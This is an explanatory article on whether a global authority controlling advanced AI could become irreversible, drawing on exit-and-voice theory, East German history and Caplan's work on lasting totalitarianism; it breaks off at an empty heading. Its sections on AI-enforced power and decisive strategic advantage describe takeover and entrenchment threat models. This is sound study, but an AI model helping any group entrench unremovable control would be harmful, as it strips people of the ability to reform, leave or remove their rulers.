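# Irreversibility of a global authority that controls advanced AI

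## What a global AI authority would be and what would make it irreversible

A global AI authority is a worldwide body with the power to monitor the development of advanced AI and enforce limits on it, whether or not the body builds AI itself. People propose one because they think some AI systems would be too dangerous for any company or country to build, and because a national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue. A worldwide authority would close that gap, but it would also remove things that have long helped people get rid of bad governments, such as a foreign power willing to help, a safe place to organise from, a quarrel over who rules next, or soldiers who refuse an order. If the authority also had AI far more capable than anyone else's, and turned out to be cruel, corrupt or mistaken, there might be nothing anyone could do about it.

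The AI in question is often called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds them in almost every one. Diplomatic news from 2026 uses the second term much more loosely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, uses a narrower definition. In the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he described superintelligent systems as fully autonomous agents that could overpower a country's security institutions and that no human would control. If he is right, no authority could control a superintelligence, and the danger would come from the AI itself. The worry about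 an irreversible authority assumes instead that somebody learns to make very capable AI obey.

### Three forms the authority could take

The most modest form is a treaty inspectorate. States would agree to limits on the most capable systems, and inspectors would check for violations and shut down computing sites that broke the rules. Miotti's case for a ban on superintelligence explains why inspection could work. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds. The American firm NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images; the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Under Miotti's own scheme, member states would police themselves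 at home and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, without an inspectorate. A body that could close a site over its host's objection would need its own force or a standing right to use someone else's.

Miotti also warns that, within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could reduce the resources needed to build a superintelligence below what anyone can monitor. An inspectorate would then have to give up its task or start inspecting sites much smaller than giant data centres. So even a body that begins with a narrow job could have a respectable reason to ask for wider powers.

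A second form is an international monopoly on frontier development. One laboratory under an international board would do all the work on the most capable systems, and everyone else would have to stay some distance behind. The monopoly would also need an inspectorate's powers to check that others obey the ban on competing. Unlike an inspectorate, which can forbid a dangerous system without having one, the monopoly would by design have the best AI in the world, and its lead would grow every year that the laboratory advances and the ban holds. A cautious board could slow its own research to keep that lead small, but nothing outside the board would oblige it to do so.

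The third form could arise without anyone intending it. A coalition of governments could build AGI together, the AGI could speed up further AI research, and the project could end up stronger than the rest of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note described as work in progress, discusses what sort of project would make the best accidental world government. Its central concept is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a project would gain one depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated the burst of progress is, and Forethought does not claim to know. The note's tentative suggestions include an explicitly interim charter, which the members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years.

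A global AI authority could also change form or be taken over. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, points out in an article on lasting totalitarian rule that totalitarian movements have seized control of democratic countries from inside, and that a powerful global institution would be a larger prize. Existing international bodies enforce their rules slowly and unevenly, which limits what anyone would gain by capturing one. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how to weigh the danger of capture against the need for enforcement strong enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

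### What exists in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no global AI authority exists in any of these forms. In September, President Trump and several American technology executives signed a voluntary accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. The United States and China also have a dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. As described, neither arrangement gives anyone the power to close a laboratory.

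Calls for something stronger are now common, and so is resistance to them. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, though dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits, up to a ban. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, had already reported that Washington would press the other large economies not to set up new oversight bodies. Even a draft UN resolution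 about the organisation's role in *discussing* civilian AI, which is far less than a worldwide body with enforcement powers, split a General Assembly committee by 79 votes to 57, with the United States and the European Union objecting, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

### Reform, exit and overthrow

An authority is irreversible when those subject to it can no longer reform it, leave it or overthrow it without unbearable losses. Reform uses the authority's own procedures, such as a members' vote to replace the board or amend the charter. Exit means getting out of the authority's reach, as when a person moves away or a state withdraws. Overthrow covers everything that ends the authority against its will, from war and revolt to cutting off its money or electricity. Because the definition depends on how much people would lose, irreversibility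 is a matter of degree. A body that a general strike could bring down is much less irreversible than one that only a nuclear war could.

A country can leave most international organisations without wrecking them. But if a well-equipped country leaves an AI treaty, it may build the system that the treaty exists to prevent. Those who design the authority therefore have a motive to close off exit before either of the other routes.

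An authority is *removable* if some group outside it can end it without its consent, by means that would work in practice. This is a stricter test than not being irreversible. For example, if an authority is run by a conscientious board that always gives way to public pressure, people can reform it for now, but they cannot remove it, because their influence depends on the board remaining conscientious.

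Whichever route people take, four things have to be in place. (The list is a working tool made for this reference and does not come from the literature.)

- **Someone can tell that removal is warranted.** This takes information that the authority does not control, and it is harder here than in most fields. An AI authority would have sound reasons to keep what it knows about dangerous methods secret, and the same secrecy would cover its mistakes.
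- **Enough actors can agree on it.** Millions of people may each want the authority gone and still do nothing, if none of them knows that the others want it too, or if they cannot settle on a moment and a replacement.
- **They have means that work without the authority's consent.** Troops would count, and so would control of the budget, the chip supply or the codes that the authority's machines need. A right to complain to the authority would not.
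- **They can bear the consequences.** These include reprisals if the attempt fails, and also whatever follows if it succeeds.

None of the four conditions for removing an authority can make up for the lack of another. People would need both the knowledge that something is wrong and the force to act on it, for example. An authority could therefore become irreversible through secrecy alone, or through fear alone, even if the other conditions were still met.

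### Tyranny, legal entrenchment and durability

Irreversibility is easy to confuse with some of its neighbours. Three invented cases pull them apart.

A global AI authority could be irreversible without being tyrannical. It might stop dangerous projects, leave people otherwise free, and listen to criticism, even though nobody could dismiss it. Irreversibility combined with tyranny is called stable totalitarianism, which means total control of society, usually imagined as worldwide, by a regime that lasts for an extremely long time. 80,000 Hours describes that time as centuries or millennia in one place and as many millennia or perpetuity in another. It puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The figure is low partly because the organisation expects people to fight such a regime. People might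 welcome a benevolent authority, so the estimate can't be used to judge how likely an irreversible authority is.

An irreversible global AI authority is worrying even if it seems good, because its subjects have no remedy if it changes or if they were wrong about it in the first place. Formation Research, a group that studies how features of the world become permanent, reports two versions of the second concern. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a kind of dystopia that its inhabitants want because they are wrong about how much better the world could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill observes that values that seem worth making permanent today may look parochial to later generations, as the values of a slave-owning society look to us.

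The second case is an authority whose charter lets two thirds of the member states change any article, dismiss any officer or dissolve the whole body. Its monitoring and enforcement run on AI systems that take instructions only from the board. If the states vote to dissolve the authority and the board refuses, they have the law on their side but no way to enforce their decision, because the third condition, means that work without the board's consent, has failed.

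An authority could become irreversible without anyone plotting it. Forethought notes that whoever builds an AGI has to decide which constitution or specification it should follow, and that the most obvious choice gives the governing board the last word, including on changes to the constitution. By contrast, a body whose charter forbids amendment forever can still be weak if it depends on national budgets and borrowed police, because governments can stop funding it. Legal entrenchment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for irreversibility.

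In the third case, everyone knows how to abolish the authority, and a majority of states could do it quickly. They don't dare because each would then have to assume that the others were racing to build the systems the authority had banned. Ord describes a similar situation, a dystopia that people do not want but whose structure makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate on changing it. The difference here is that states can coordinate on abolishing the authority but cannot trust one another afterward.

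Whether that body is irreversible depends on how dangerous the race after its abolition would be. If abolition would probably mean extinction, nobody could accept the risk, and the authority is irreversible even if no formal barrier protects it. If abolition would mean a few anxious years while states put together a successor, the authority is only durable, and having a successor ready would make it easier still to remove. The danger may be hard to judge because the authority itself may be the main source of evidence about it, so people who doubt its warnings may have no way to check them. And if Miotti is right that the ingredients of superintelligence will get cheaper, abolition becomes more dangerous over time. States that could have accepted the risk of ending the authority in its fifth year might not be able to in its thirtieth, even if its charter had stayed the same.

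Much of the literature uses the term "lock-in" for durability alone, which is a weaker idea than irreversibility. Formation Research takes a definition from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it is very likely to persist for a very long time. The group's own version is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China and the pyramids. Lock-in concerns how long something is likely to last, while irreversibility concerns whether people could undo it. An authority that its members keep renewing for a thousand years because they like it would be locked in but not irreversible, and an irreversible authority might unexpectedly dissolve itself.

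A last related concept is the singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The definition leaves open whether the agency is kind and whether anyone can end it. A joint AGI project that had become a world government would qualify, but a treaty inspectorate that left all other business to national governments hardly would. Formation Research reports the physicist Jess Riedel's argument that if an AGI singleton has values that do not change, those values are locked in. Much of the case for irreversibility consists of reasons to think that AI could keep a singleton's values from changing.

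### The argument in numbered form

80,000 Hours finds that no oppressive regime has kept itself unchanged for much more than a century. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for four years, and the Nazis held Germany for twelve. 80,000 Hours attributes this to outside competitors, resistance at home, and the trouble that follows when leaders die and institutions or values shift. It argues that advanced AI could help a dictator overcome each of these. The same argument can be applied to a global AI authority, whether its character is good or bad.

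1. **No outside.** The authority's reach covers the whole world. Nobody can move beyond it, organise against it from a safe place, or compare life under it with life under some other government.
2. **No succession crisis.** There is never a moment at which it is unclear who commands. Leaders may live much longer than they do now, or AI systems may carry on with their instructions after they die.
3. **No drift of purpose.** The authority goes on wanting what it wanted at the start. Human institutions change as one generation replaces another, but software can hold a goal constant, with digital error correction to repair any damage.
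4. **No disobedient staff.** Machines do the watching and the enforcing, so no order depends on an officer, a clerk or a soldier who might refuse it.
5. **No rival able to resist.** The authority's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, and the authority uses the lead to stop anyone from catching up.
6. **Therefore** reform, exit and overthrow are all closed, or open only at a cost that nobody could bear, and they stay closed. The authority is irreversible.

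If any premise is false, there is a possible way to end the authority, though it may not work in practice. A dispute over succession achieves little if the machines obey whoever wins. An authority with perfectly loyal machines can still fall to an equally armed neighbour. The three forms also differ in which premises they meet at the start. An inspectorate with human inspectors, in a world of national armies, fails the fourth and fifth premises at first and would have to change a great deal to meet them. A joint AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage would meet the fifth almost by definition, and it could use that advantage to make the others true.

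## Why governments that people can leave are easier to check

The argument for irreversibility begins with the claim that people under a worldwide authority have nowhere else to go. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) writes that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving things, which he calls voice. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, for example, families who found a chief too demanding would join another band, so a chief who wanted to keep his followers had a reason to treat them well.

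In 1956, another economist, Charles Tiebout, had built a model of local government based on exit. Each town in the model offers a package of taxes and services, and residents who know what every town offers settle in the one that suits them best. A badly run town loses people to its neighbours. The model makes the strong assumptions that people can move freely, that they have many towns to choose from, and that no town's services help or harm people in neighbouring towns. If advanced AI is as dangerous as those who want a global authority believe, the last assumption fails, because a disaster that began in one country's laboratory could reach everyone else.

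Being able to leave can also strengthen members' voice in policy. In Scott Gehlbach's game-theoretic version of Hirschman's argument, leaders can choose policies that persuade members to stay, and members with a say in policy get a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. If members can't leave, leaders gain nothing by persuading them to stay, so members lose that bargaining power.

### Somin and Kant on world government

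In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2017) applies this reasoning to the whole world. He opposes a world state because he favours nearly open borders. One ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study what governments do. Someone who moves abroad gets the government they chose, so they have good reason to learn about it first. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, people would have nowhere to move. A world government would also end competition between governments for workers and investment, and leave no freer society for others to imitate.

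People could vote out a democratic world government. Somin accepts that this would reduce the danger, but he doubts that the government would stay democratic. A constant 1% chance of dictatorship each year amounts to a chance of about 63% over a century. National democracies face a similar risk, but if one becomes a dictatorship, its citizens can try to move to another democracy.

Immanuel Kant raised an older version of this worry in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He thought a world republic was right in theory, but that states would never agree to one, so he settled for a league of independent states. He also thought that separate states, even with the risk of war between them, were better than a single power that had absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a power would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into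 anarchy. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects this fear with a world state created by coercion, so the fear applies more directly to an AGI project that overpowers everyone else than to a treaty that states sign willingly.

Kant expected a world government to become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because a ruler's control weakens with distance. People who cite him against world government seldom discuss the collapse, though the argument for irreversibility needs the despotism to last. AI systems might watch people and enforce laws as well in a remote province as in the capital. If they could, Kant's reason for expecting a collapse would no longer hold.

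### Refuge, comparison and rescue

Places outside a government's control are useful to the people under it in at least three ways. People in danger can take refuge there, provided that somebody lets them in. Kant allowed a state to turn strangers away if this would not destroy them, and he gave nobody a right to settle. People who have never lived under another government can also look abroad and see that life could be different. Finally, outsiders can put pressure on the government or rescue its people, by means ranging from trade sanctions and smuggled printing presses to invasion. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, and the economist Bryan Caplan's theory of lasting totalitarianism relies heavily on the absence of foreign rivals.

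Other countries can provide refuge or a basis for comparison without providing both. A country might shelter refugees but do nothing else for the people who remain, while a foreign broadcast can reach people who have no hope of getting out. In East Germany, for example, the government closed off much of the refuge but never got rid of the comparison.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961. The outflow peaked at around 330,000 in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising, according to *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)* from German History in Documents and Images. *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, a history on the city of Berlin's website, reports that roughly half of those who left were under 25. About half a million people crossed between the two halves of Berlin each day and could see how the other side lived.

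A government that is losing its young people can try to become more attractive. Ireland did so in the 1950s, when emigration to Britain reached its highest rate in a century, about 15 people per thousand each year. In 1958 the country adopted a national economic plan without opposition. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy with fewer jobs. East Germany instead stopped people from leaving by building the Berlin Wall. Emigration puts pressure on rulers, but it does not force them to improve, and those who can close the border may find that easier.

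East Germans continued to reach the West after the Berlin Wall was built. The Berlin Wall Foundation's *Flight & Division* puts their number at about 787,000 by the time the Wall fell in November 1989. Only a small number of them climbed the Wall or crossed the fortified border. The foundation estimates that about 570,000 got out by repeatedly demanding permission to leave, although they had no legal right to it and the state punished them for asking. Carol Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only form of collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule.

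Hirschman had mostly thought of exit and voice as alternatives, because exit leaves fewer people to protest. Many socialists and would-be revolutionaries were among the Europeans who emigrated to America in the nineteenth century, and he cites a study of Italy before the First World War in which higher emigration went with a lower socialist vote. The political damage may last for decades. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, covers the million or more Germans who emigrated to the United States after the failed revolutions of 1848. A one-standard-deviation rise in emigration in those years went with a Nazi vote 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher some eighty years later. Other causes could have intervened over so long a period, but the result fits the idea that a country suffers politically when its dissidents leave.

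In 1989, reformers in Hungary removed the controls on their western border. Large numbers of East Germans left through it, while crowds at home protested. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, concludes that the flight and the demonstrations together brought down the regime. Some of the demonstrators wanted to leave, and others chanted "we're staying here", which activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman could also mean "you won't get rid of us".

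Under a worldwide authority, there would be no outside country like Hungary for people to leave through, and no outside power like the Soviet Union, whose weakening control over the region made it possible for the revolt to succeed. East Germany is an unusually favourable example of how other countries can help, though, because it had a richer neighbour where people spoke the same language and East Germans were treated as citizens. Most people under a bad government have much less waiting for them across the border, so they would lose less than the East Germans would have if there were nowhere else to go.

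### Did Europe benefit from having many rulers?

Some eighteenth-century writers noticed that rulers behave better when people and wealth can leave. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, a paper promise of payment that let merchants send money abroad without a trace, had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they intended. Adam Smith observed that an owner of capital would move it elsewhere if tax inspectors became too intrusive. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot predicted that the refuge America offered would force European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman collects all three remarks.

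The historians Eric Jones and Walter Scheidel attribute Europe's wealth partly to its political division. Scheidel argues that Europe gained because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Because the continent had many rulers, a heretic or inventor rejected by one could turn to another. Martin Luther survived the emperor's ban because the Elector of Saxony hid him, and Columbus found backing in Castile after the king of Portugal turned him down.

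The thesis has well-known problems. Europe's states fought one another for centuries, and the deaths have to be weighed against the inventions. Song China was a large empire and one of the most inventive societies of its time, while India was divided among many states for long periods and did not industrialise first. Having somewhere to go also does not always make people freer. Hirschman mentions an old argument that empty land can encourage slavery, because landlords have a strong motive to enslave workers who could otherwise easily leave.

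Most of these objections concern economic growth, but the worry about a global AI authority depends only on the claim that dissenters sometimes survive because no single ruler can reach them everywhere. Luther's case shows that this happens, even if the causes of the industrial revolution remain unknown.

### When competition lowers standards

People want an AI authority because they think competition between governments can do harm. If one country demands a year of safety tests, a developer can move to a country that demands none, and each government then has a reason to relax its rules before its neighbours do. Hirschman saw the same thing happen with money. Montesquieu had welcomed capital flight as a restraint on kings, but by the 1970s it had become a way for the rich to block taxes and social reforms.

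Somin is more trusting of competition. In a later version of his essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he criticises the proposal for a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms because it would stop countries from competing by offering lower rates. He would leave problems that cross borders to a handful of major powers. Each is so large that the arrangement would fail without it, so none can benefit while leaving the work to the others. This may be enough for greenhouse gases, because a small country that doesn't cooperate does little damage. It is less reassuring for AI, because a small country with enough chips might be able to host a system that every other country had agreed not to build.

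So there is a good case for closing this kind of exit, but closing it still removes a check on the authority. The argument about falling standards applies to developers who want to build forbidden systems. It gives no reason to stop a former inspector from moving abroad and publishing what she knows about the authority's mistakes. An authority that treated both as the same kind of security threat would restrict exit much more than its purpose required.

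### Moving around inside a federation

People might not need somewhere outside the authority's control to go if it leaves them plenty of choice within. Somin admits that a world government might even give people more places to live, by opening borders that national governments now keep closed. But he adds that many governments restrict movement within their own territory, and a world government might too.

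Free movement within a federation lets people escape a bad member government, but not the federation itself. A person who moves from Texas to Oregon is still subject to American federal law. Somin also points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often in a crisis, and he expects a world federation to do the same. These examples are less alarming than he suggests, because all three countries are still democracies, and their states and provinces still raise taxes, run police forces and take the central government to court. Member governments can be useful bases for opposing the federal government even when people can't escape it by moving between them.

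People with nowhere to go may also fight harder to improve the place they are in. Hirschman expected owners of capital in the largest countries to take more trouble over public opinion, and to accept more reforms, because they had no better country to send their money to. Leonard Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* similarly argues that people's power doesn't come only from being able to leave easily, since limits on exit can help bring them together to act. A worldwide authority would keep all its critics, but whether that helped would depend on what it let them do. East Germany kept most of its critics in after 1961 and lasted another twenty-eight years. The protests that ended it came once a way out had opened again.

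### Would a body confined to AI leave the other exits open?

The most obvious objection to Somin's argument is that a global AI authority need not be a world government. If its mandate covered only AI, countries could still compete over taxes, schools and immigration. A persecuted journalist could flee to a country with a free press, and people could compare life in Denmark and Belarus. States that kept their own armies and economies could pressure the authority or each other.

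A global authority would immediately leave developers of forbidden systems with no country to move to, as it intends. It would also end comparison between countries with different rules, a loss that would be harder to notice. An ordinary regulator sometimes learns of its mistakes from abroad, when a medicine it rejected turns out to work well in another country. If the authority banned a type of AI everywhere, there would be no country that had allowed it, so nobody could learn whether it would have caused a disaster or cured several diseases.

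Somin warns that strong global institutions tend to become a world state "in all but name". Yet he praises the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which reduced the pollution that destroys the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization, which he says works without turning into a world government. These examples show that global institutions with narrow powers can stay within them. But refrigerants are a small part of economic life, and the World Trade Organization can't switch off a country's trade. Hospitals, banks, factories and air defences could all come to need AI to function, and an authority over AI would then have power over all of them.

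Suppose a small country grants asylum to a critic whom the authority wants to silence. The authority has no power over asylum, but its inspectors can cite a safety problem in the country's data centres and suspend their licences indefinitely. Hospitals slow down, the payment system fails, and the government begins to reconsider sheltering the critic. Other governments see this and stop taking in critics themselves. The authority's mandate still covers only AI, but its critics have lost their refuge, and these governments have lost much of their ability to put pressure on it.

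How likely this is depends on which AI the authority controls. A monopoly that supplies the AI everyone depends on can shut off a hospital's AI at any time. A treaty inspectorate that forbids only a few extremely capable systems can't, because the hospital doesn't need its permission to run any others. The inspectorate is therefore much safer in this respect, at least until the cheaper methods that Miotti warns of give it a reason to license ordinary computers too.

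## Succession crises and the theory of lasting totalitarian rule

If one authority governs the whole world, neither its subjects nor its future leaders can compare it with another government. Whether future leaders can make that comparison matters a great deal in Bryan Caplan's theory of lasting totalitarian rule. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended so soon and whether later ones could avoid the same fate. The chapter is about regimes that use terror, propaganda and control of the economy to turn people into willing servants, but part of its answer would apply to any authority that has to pass power from one leader to the next.

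### How the totalitarian regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan concludes that a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled until he died of natural causes.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed control. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of the Soviet state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. As the leadership aged, the party struggled to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle after Mao's death and let farmers work largely for themselves.

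Caplan argues that the totalitarian regimes in the Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Many people in the West believe instead that the regimes changed because their systems did not work, but in his account they were most secure when they performed worst. Nobody came close to overthrowing Stalin or Mao while they were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

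He attributes this change of heart mainly to the existence of freer countries next door. News that foreigners were richer and happier leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see it for themselves. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off foreign contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then lose access to foreign ideas and fall behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

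A totalitarian world government would escape this choice. Its leaders would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Stagnation might even help, because a ban on all change is easier to follow than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, provided that none of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

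Caplan acknowledges that there is little historical evidence for this theory. The collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that he counts them as basically one observation. North Korea also fits the theory less well than he suggests. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he did not dismantle his grandfather's system when he inherited it. Seeing a freer country may weaken an heir's faith in the regime, but an heir can also understand what he would lose by reforming it.

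### World government and technology as the main dangers

Caplan concludes from this history that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. He is less worried about better surveillance of ordinary citizens, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who threaten such a regime are secret sceptics inside the party, who may rise to the top before anybody finds out what they think.

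Bryan Caplan expects world government to come gradually and by consent, if it comes at all. Fear of a common danger could help bring it about. He imagines a global environmental agency that starts with treaties, pressures countries that refuse to join, and ends up running much of its members' domestic policy because environmental rules affect the whole economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised two objections. In correspondence with Caplan, he suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. In a 2006 paper, he had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subdue the rest without anyone's consent. Caplan answered that a democratic world government could still decay, with no free country left to help. He also thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough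 before its discoverer could remake world politics. This second answer is weaker against an authority whose job is to stop AI methods from spreading.

Caplan grants that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He doubts that this condition usually holds, because many problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be less harmful than the remedies.

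### What the probability estimates are worth

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap, accurate genetic tests for personality, he puts the chance at 3% if parents remain free to decide how to use them and 10% if governments regulate them extensively.

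Political unification therefore changes his estimate by a factor of 250, while control over genetic testing changes it by a factor of about three. His figures also imply that a single world state is at most 20% likely, though he doesn't say so, because he puts the risk under such a state at 25% and the overall risk at 5%.

It isn't clear which of Caplan's figures fits a global AI authority. A treaty inspectorate would leave the number of countries unchanged, which suggests the 0.1% figure. But Caplan also observes that countries can stay independent in name while handing over much of their sovereignty, and a count of countries would not show that. He calls his estimates guesswork. On the blog Econlib in 2008, he added that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

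The 80,000 Hours estimate of below 1%, from Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), rests on similar guesses. Clare multiplies a 25% chance that technology will make lasting entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group will try it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed, to get about 0.3% over roughly the next century. Caplan's 5% over ten centuries averages about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates look close.

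That agreement is weak evidence because the article's estimate has changed so much between versions. According to *David Althaus's Shortform*, a comment by the researcher David Althaus, the original figure was about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the present one. Even then, Althaus thought the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future was considerably higher. The estimate is mostly useful for seeing which steps its author thinks matter.

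### Why a ruler is in danger with or without an heir

Caplan's theory needs succession to be difficult, and political scientists have a good explanation of why it is. If a ruler names an heir, the heir stands to gain power from the ruler's death and can collect allies while waiting for it. This is known as the crown-prince problem. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters face the coordination problem. They can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he is gone, so they prepare for a struggle, and some may start it early because whoever strikes first becomes the person for others to rally around.

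The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, was a reasonable compromise for kings. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son of fifteen can wait for his forty-year-old father to die, unlike a brother of thirty-eight, who may not outlive the king.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested the idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

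| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elite elects the monarch | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Primogeniture became more common over the centuries, so these differences could reflect calmer times. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore controlled for the date, parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The risk of deposition at any given moment was still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was about two thirds lower when they compared different periods within the same state, which makes it harder to argue that stable countries happened to have primogeniture. A king might still have introduced the rule when his position was already improving.

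Inheritance by brothers did worst, even though it was fairly clear who would rule next. Kokkonen and Sundell infer that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one his own age. However, *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that in 27 European monarchies a large family reduced a monarch's risk of deposition, mainly by protecting him from nobles outside the family.

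Succession could also be dangerous for everyone else. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) uses the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. Because nobody chose the timing of these deaths, they help separate the effect of a succession from that of a crisis already under way. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, and wars of succession became much rarer as hereditary monarchy replaced elective monarchy.

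Modern dictators also have the most to fear from people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) tallied how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. According to Kokkonen and Sundell's summary of his figures, most departures were unconstitutional, and members of the ruling elite arranged more than two thirds of those.

### What happens when a dictator dies

A dictator's death in office rarely brings down the regime. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when leaders left by other means, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. In a summary for Good Authority, the two researchers report coups in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% of those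 in which a leader left by other means. They found the same pattern over the following five years.

A leader's death is more disruptive when power rests on the leader's personal network rather than on a party or an army. Even so, about 80% of regimes built on a personal network survive it, according to a researcher in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

Comparing a ruler's death with other departures makes death look safer for a regime than it is. Coups, revolts and invasions are often attempts to end the regime, so regimes often end with them. A dictator who stays in power until he dies has also usually defeated his rivals and built a system that suits the people around him. Still, an 87% survival rate is high even without the comparison, and it weakens the claim that authoritarian rule depends on a particular ruler staying alive.

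Caplan's theory still holds in a narrower form, in which a leader's death can change how a regime uses power even if the regime survives. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes a change of leader from a change of regime, since someone from the same leadership group may replace an autocrat who loses power. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's. But in Caplan's account, new leaders gave up the worst of the terror after both deaths. The statistics show that a ruling group usually keeps power when its leader dies, but not that it keeps using power for the same purpose.

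The statistics also cover only a few years after each death, while the worry about AI concerns centuries. Suppose every ruler lasts twenty years and a regime has an 87% chance of surviving each ruler's death. About half of regimes would last a century, a quarter would last two centuries, and one in a thousand would last a millennium. If AI raised the survival rate to 99% per death, about 60% would last a millennium. The calculation leaves out every other threat, and a regime probably gets better at succession with practice. But it shows how both findings can be right, since the danger from a single succession is usually small but adds up to a large one over fifty successions.

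Succession crises don't give subjects much control. Soviet citizens were lucky that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin, but they hadn't chosen him and couldn't have dismissed him if he had been worse. An authority with frequent succession crises has more chances to change, though its subjects may have no more power to remove it.

### How AI might solve the problem of succession

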